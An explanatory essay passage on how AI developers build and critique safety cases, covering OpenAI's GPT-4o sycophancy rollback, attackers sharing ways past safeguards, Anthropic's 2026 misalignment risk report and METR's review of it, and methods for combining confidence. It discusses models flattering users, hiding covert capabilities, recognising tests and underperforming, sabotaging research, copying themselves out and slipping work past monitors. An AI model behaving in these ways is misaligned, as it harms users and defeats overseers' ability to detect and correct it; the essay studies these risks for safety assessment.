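OpenAI said that many people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been a primary focus, but it did not identify any group of users as missing from the A/B test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

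An average can hide such users. Suppose that 2% of people are seeking advice in a crisis, and that the update cuts their approval from 70% to 40% but raises everyone else's from 70% to 73%. Overall approval rises to about 72%, and the update passes. If the people in crisis also enjoy the flattery, even measuring their approval separately will not reveal the harm. Reweighting the results cannot correct this, because the test measured approval instead of harm.

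Small tests also tend to miss rare harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, so harm to one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people a week.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase. That should produce more detailed feedback, but the volunteers may have little in common with people who turn to a chatbot in distress.

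### Why attackers are not a sample

The reweighting formula assumes that the share of each type of user stays stable among new users and that one person's result does not affect another's. Attackers fit neither assumption, because they are more likely to use a model if they hear that it is useful to them or badly protected. A developer therefore cannot estimate the number of attackers from last year's users, or from a public collection of chats such as the one outside auditors used in place of OpenAI's private data.

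Attackers search for weak points and can share what they find. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts in a test. If 1,000 attackers each try ten times, at least one will almost certainly get through. If that person publishes the method, the others may succeed nearly every time until the developer blocks it. So even an accurate test of people working separately can overstate how well the safeguard will work once attackers share methods.

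The best result in a trial matters more than the average when one person could cause a disaster. Anthropic set its benchmark for the virus protocols at a mean of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The best of the 12 people using Mythos Preview had two. Among thousands of users with similar training, someone might well have none, even if the mean stayed above four.

### Assumptions about attackers in a safety case

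One reply is to show a limit on what anyone could do with the model, so that it matters less who uses it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach to cyberattacks. Its template is for an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model lacks the capabilities to cause the harm, so it does not rely on safeguards.

The developer first lists threats, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, sets a score that would indicate danger and tests the model. Assumptions about attackers come in at several points:

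| Step | Assumption about attackers | Support that Goemans and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threats | The developer knows which attackers and methods matter, including any that governments keep secret | Earlier research and advice from national security agencies |
| Set the dangerous score | Volunteers perform like real attackers with the same skills | Experiments and expert judgement |
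| Bring out the model's full ability | Attackers cannot get much more from the model than the testers can | The best known methods and a cautious threshold |
| Set aside unknown kinds of attack | New attacks will appear slowly enough for the developer to respond | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case and a way to take the model offline |

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each of these. Volunteers may be less determined than criminals, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. A cautious threshold leaves room for such advantages. If a model would become dangerous at a score of 50%, and better tools might add 20 points, the developer can set its limit at 30%. The developer still has to justify the 20-point estimate, and attackers have good reason to hide their best methods.

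The template also advises developers to test at least the "easiest" threats, which need the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is convincing when the model itself fails simple tasks after a thorough attempt to bring out its abilities, but less so when the evidence is that novices failed in a trial, since an expert might have recognized the model's mistakes and used the rest of its advice.

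Monitoring gives the developer some protection when attackers share their methods. If an attacker publishes a way past a safeguard, the developer can see it and block it, while keeping it secret means giving up help from others. But a single secret attack may be enough to cause a disaster. Goemans and colleagues also note that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

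In 2024, developers relied largely on inability arguments. They can no longer do so for some of the strongest models. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. The safety of such models depends much more on safeguards, and a developer has to plan for the person most likely to find a gap in them, such as a contractor on a platform where the classifiers are not running.

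## Whether several arguments together are stronger than one

Few developers rely on a single argument. The company with the chat assistant could say that the successor will be a safe agent because earlier models behaved well, because monitoring of its training found nothing that rewarded bad behaviour, and because it passed a stress test in a mock office. Any of these arguments might be wrong, but if only one needs to be right, a reader can be more confident in the conclusion than any single argument would justify. The size of the increase depends on whether the arguments could all be wrong for the same reason.

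Engineers call a case that supports one claim with several arguments a multi-legged argument. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for one when software controls a reactor's safety system. One leg has to show that the developers worked to a high standard, and the other consists of independent checks on the finished product. Bloomfield and Littlewood analysed such arguments in 2003 and compared them to a system that runs several programs written by different teams, so that it keeps working when one fails. The comparison also suggests that the legs may fail together, since in a well-known experiment from 1986, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

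### What a shared premise costs

If three arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three rely on one premise, which has a 5% chance of being false. Each argument still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, so its other faults account for about 5.3% when the premise is true. The chance that all three are wrong is then

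$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 5\%$$

This is about 50 times the first figure. More arguments that use the same premise could not bring it below 5%, but better evidence for the premise would reduce it.

If all three arguments fail, their conclusion could still be true, but the reader has no more reason to believe it than before. For a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the successor is dangerous, a 5% chance that the shared premise is false leaves a risk of about 1% (5% of 20%).

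Arguments that look different can share a premise. A clean record, clean training data and a clean audit come from different teams using different methods, but a model good enough at hiding its aims might produce all three.

### When supporting evidence lowers confidence

In 2007 Littlewood and Wright modelled an argument about a safety system with two legs, one based on testing and the other on a formal check that the program met its specification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt left by the first to a third. But in some cases, adding an entirely favourable second leg reduced confidence. They took no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

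An invented example shows how it can happen. The company is 80% sure that its successor is safe and 90% sure that its automated grader works. A broken grader would flag nothing. The successor first goes through the mock office, where a working grader would pass every safe model and 5% of unsafe ones. The same grader then reviews a month of trial logs. The logs contain many harmless oddities, so a working grader would raise at least one flag 70% of the time even if the model were safe, and 90% of the time if it were unsafe. The successor passes the mock office, and the log review raises no flags.

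| Evidence | Chance that the grader is broken | Confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% |
| Log review only | 30% | 88.6% |
| Mock office only | 12% | 96.5% |
| Both | 32% | 93.4% |

Either result alone raises confidence that the model is safe. But a log review with no flags also makes it more likely that the grader is broken, which weakens the evidence from the mock office. If a person with the same chances of raising a flag as a working grader had reviewed the logs instead, confidence would have risen to 98.8%.

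### How Anthropic adds up the risk

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims so readers can trace which claims depend on which. The argument covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and eight pathways by which they could cause catastrophic harm, such as sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code, or copying themselves to outside computers.

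Anthropic divides the misalignment that could cause such harm into three kinds. Known misalignment is any that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if its triggers are narrow enough for training and testing to miss. The total risk through the eight pathways is then

$$\sum_i P_i \, H_i \, U_i$$

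Here $P_i$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $i$ occurs, $H_i$ the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | How harmful is it? | Would someone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
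| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Covered by the next column | Low expected harm, allowing for how likely it is (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threats well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but doesn't help anyone measure the quantities in it. He also notes that Claim 8 alone would keep the overall rating at "low" or higher, because the risks are added together and can't cancel each other out.

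The division into kinds also has a weakness, because bad behaviour that counts as context-dependent sounds narrow but could occur in most real use. Mowshowitz observes that the context that triggers it could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or a test.

Claim 3 is itself a multi-legged argument. Anthropic judges severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models (the continuity argument), "somewhat unlikely" based on its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, "somewhat unlikely" based on how it trained the new models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment. It concludes from these four judgments that such misalignment is "very unlikely". If "unlikely" leaves a 10% chance that an argument is wrong and "somewhat unlikely" leaves 25%, the chance that all four are wrong is about 0.06% if they are independent, but it could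 be much larger if they share a premise.

### The claim beneath the others

The most important shared premise is Claim 1, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Covert capabilities are those a model would need to deliberately evade oversight. Without this premise, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment would be little evidence that there is none.

Claim 2 needs this premise because a known fault, such as recklessness in finishing a task, could otherwise stem from a worse aim. Claim 4 needs it because Anthropic judges whether a model has hidden triggers partly by its failure to find evidence of them. Claim 5 assumes that a model attempting sabotage would try several times and leave evidence that monitors could detect. Claim 7 relies on detection for some of its pathways. Claim 8 depends on the premise least, since it mainly concerns whether people could tamper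 with training unnoticed and whether they would want to. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

The four arguments for Claim 3 would not all fail together, though. The continuity argument and the argument from experiments with deliberately misaligned models, which mostly used earlier generations, depend only on earlier, weaker models having been bad at hiding things. If only Mythos 5 and Model 2 had become good at hiding things, these two arguments would still give some support, but a clean alignment assessment would be much weaker evidence.

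Claim 1 also links quantities that the formula multiplies. Some invented numbers for pervasive misalignment show why this matters:

| | If Claim 1 is true (95% likely) | If Claim 1 is false (5% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the misalignment exists | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Share of harm that nobody prevents | 10% | 90% | 14% |

An analyst who multiplied the two averages would get about 0.08%. But the same failure that lets misalignment go unnoticed also lets the harm through, so the right calculation is

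$$0.95 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 0.46\%$$

The answer is more than five times as large, and about 98% of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. To use the formula correctly, an analyst has to estimate the share of harm people would prevent if the misalignment already existed and nobody had found it, which is only about 23% in this example.

Anthropic partly allows for this by making Claim 6 weaker than Claim 5, but Mowshowitz thinks it should go further. He doubts that anyone would have prevented the harm, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection.

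### The evidence for Claim 1

Mowshowitz summarizes Anthropic's evidence as showing that its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of the reasoning they do write, at disguising their actions, and at acting selectively. A model would probably need more than one of these skills to carry out sabotage successfully, so Anthropic could be wrong about one of them and still be right about the risk.

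But the four results also share the premise that the model did not recognize the tests and underperform in all of them. Mowshowitz raises this objection, but thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now and expects it to become less so. That expectation has some support. METR doubted in 2025 that Claude Opus 4's written reasoning would reveal every kind of misaligned thinking, and GPT-6 Astra's apparent large improvement in unwritten reasoning suggests that a single release can change a lot.

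METR also reviewed the August argument and published its review on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

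The shared evidence matters more here than the veto. Reviewers who work from a developer's report can find a conclusion that doesn't follow, but they can't tell from the text that a test was faulty or that some logs are missing. If Anthropic's measurements of covert capabilities are wrong, a review based on them will repeat the error. The same reviewers could provide a more independent argument by designing and running such tests themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future work with Anthropic to have different terms.

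Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude. Praise from Claude would be poor evidence for Claim 1, because a model with strong covert capabilities could write it as easily as an honest one. Criticism is more useful because people can check it, as with Claude's concern that training might have fitted the models too closely to the alignment assessment.

### Searching for defeaters

Reviewers need a way to find shared premises that are less clearly labelled than Claim 1. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed one called eliminative argumentation. An author lists the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and tries to eliminate each of them.

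Someone who claims that a lamp will light when they press the switch could point to the hundred times it has done so. They could also list what would stop it, such as a dead bulb, a cut wire or a power failure, and check for each one. If there has been a storm since the lamp was last used, its past successes are weak evidence that it will light tonight, but checking the power would show whether the storm had cut it off. Listing and checking for possible failures therefore suits claims about new conditions, provided that someone thinks of what those conditions could break.

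Goodenough and his co-authors distinguish defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason the evidence may be unsound, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even from sound evidence. They express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as four out of five. This fraction is not a probability, because the remaining defeater may matter more than the other four together, and the count leaves out any that nobody has identified.

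In Assurance 2.0, the approach Bloomfield and Rushby developed, defeaters are part of the safety case, so reviewers can see each doubt, the answer to it, and any doubt about that answer. If a defeater is correct, the author has to change the system or the argument. A doubt may remain only if the author records it and can justify accepting it.

### One defeater worked through

Suppose the company with the chat assistant claims that if its new agent starts to do serious harm while unattended, the monitor will catch it 97% of the time. The evidence is that the monitor caught 97 of 100 staged incidents. A reviewer proposes the undercutting defeater that some of the agent's work may never reach the monitor. The staged incidents can't rule this out, because staff fed all 100 of them to the monitor directly.

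Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that the doubt is realistic. The company at first missed the fourth accidental break-in by its models because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts only while assembling material for METR.

The company tests the defeater by comparing its billing records, which list a million agent jobs in the trial, with the monitor's logs, which list only 988,000. In the missing 12,000 jobs, the agent started a second agent on another machine. These jobs make up 1.2% of the total, but they are the longest and most complicated. If half of all serious harm would occur in them, the monitor would catch less than 49% of the total harm instead of 97%.

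The defeater is therefore correct, and the claim fails as written. The company could withdraw the agent's ability to start other agents, or limit the claim to jobs that don't use that ability. Instead, it sends the second agents' logs to the monitor too, after which the two counts match.

The reviewer then questions the new answer. If the billing system gets its list of jobs from the same software that creates the logs, a job missing from one will also be missing from the other. The matching counts would then be two legs of the argument that depend on the same premise. A better comparison would use a count from a separate source, such as the number of requests the model's servers answered. If that count also matches, the company can mark the defeater as eliminated, but it still has to repeat the staged incidents with second agents, since none of the original 100 included one.

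### Putting a number on confidence

The claims in a safety case often form a chain in which every claim has to hold, so doubts about each one add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. That part has only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

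One way to combine confidence in a safety case's components is to add up the doubts. Seven components with 0.7% doubt each give a total of 4.9%, which is an upper limit on the overall doubt even when the components depend on one another. Another way is to multiply the confidences, which assumes the components are independent. Seven components at 99.3% confidence each then give about 95.2% overall, while seven at 90% give only 48%. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

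Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such levels for components that require judgements about the future, but suggest that separate arguments for a single component might help. If two independent arguments each give 90% confidence in a component, the doubt about it falls from 10% to 1%. In their example, 1% would still be slightly too much doubt, and that figure would be far too optimistic if the two arguments shared a premise.

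Estimates for each component can come from the Delphi method, in which several experts make estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But agreement among language models is weak evidence if they were trained on much the same text, and a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

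In 2017 Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed the published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Supporters had usually illustrated a method with one example that gave a sensible result, instead of testing it in experiments or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible results, and concluded that nobody should use them in deciding whether to deploy a critical system until they had been validated further.

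A formula for combining confidence in several arguments can give a misleading result. Suppose a system has ten hazards, and the developer is 99% confident about nine of them but has no evidence about the tenth. A formula that averages the ten figures, counting the tenth as zero, gives about 89%. That seems high, although the developer has no grounds for saying that the system is safe. Adding more well-studied hazards would raise the average further.

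Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the logic first. Under Assurance 2.0, a case with an unsupported step fails whatever the numbers are, and probabilities only help to weigh the doubts that remain in a sound case. Barrett and colleagues concede that credible numbers are very hard to get, but found that trying to estimate them improves the case. Developers can also use the figures to help decide which defeater to investigate first, while considering how likely each one is to be correct, how much it would damage the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve. This reasonably supports using the numbers to find weak points, but it doesn't justify releasing a model because a total came to 95%.

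### Fallacies and borrowed authority

Bad reasoning can go unnoticed in a safety case that uses no numbers. In 2006 Greenwell and three co-authors, including Holloway, drew up a list of fallacies for safety engineers, based partly on errors they had found in real safety cases. The list includes circular reasoning, samples that don't represent the system's real use, ignoring contrary evidence, and concluding that a whole system is safe because each part is.

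Another entry is arguing from ignorance, or treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. An argument from a clean record commits this fallacy unless its author can show that someone would have noticed a problem. Anthropic tries to show this with Claim 1, so its argument isn't fallacious in form, but the conclusion is only as well supported as the evidence about what models can hide.

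Mowshowitz suspects something close to a fallacy in Claim 7. The eight pathways are dangers that Anthropic had already considered when it planned its defences. Good defences against them are weak evidence of protection against a danger the company didn't foresee, just as a trading strategy's success on the data used to choose it is weak evidence that it will work next year. He would find the list more convincing if it worked like a held-out test, made up of dangers that nobody had in mind when designing the defences.

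Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument at least lets critics identify the step they dispute. Greenwell and his co-authors could find fallacies because engineers had written their reasoning down, and Mowshowitz could object to Claims 6 and 7 because Anthropic had stated them separately. An executive who approved a model on instinct might make the same mistakes and leave no record of them.

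Feakins and colleagues accept the method but question whether AI developers are using it. Writers on AI safety cases commonly justify the approach by its use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if AI developers adopt the name without the practices, such as identifying hazards before design begins and revising the case until the system is retired. They also object to dividing a case by stages, for example by writing a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Separate documents would also make it easier to miss an unexamined premise that they all share.

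Some of this criticism is becoming outdated. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 proposal covers training as well as release. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment, but they also said in 2024 that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training.

The critics disagree about how to organize opposition to a safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Barrett and colleagues instead want outside reviewers explicitly tasked with finding flaws in the developer's own argument. This seems better when arguments share a premise, because a separate risk case could ignore the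 premise on which the developer's whole argument depends.

A deeper objection is that developers should spend their time collecting evidence rather than arranging it into an argument. Feakins and colleagues attribute this view to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.
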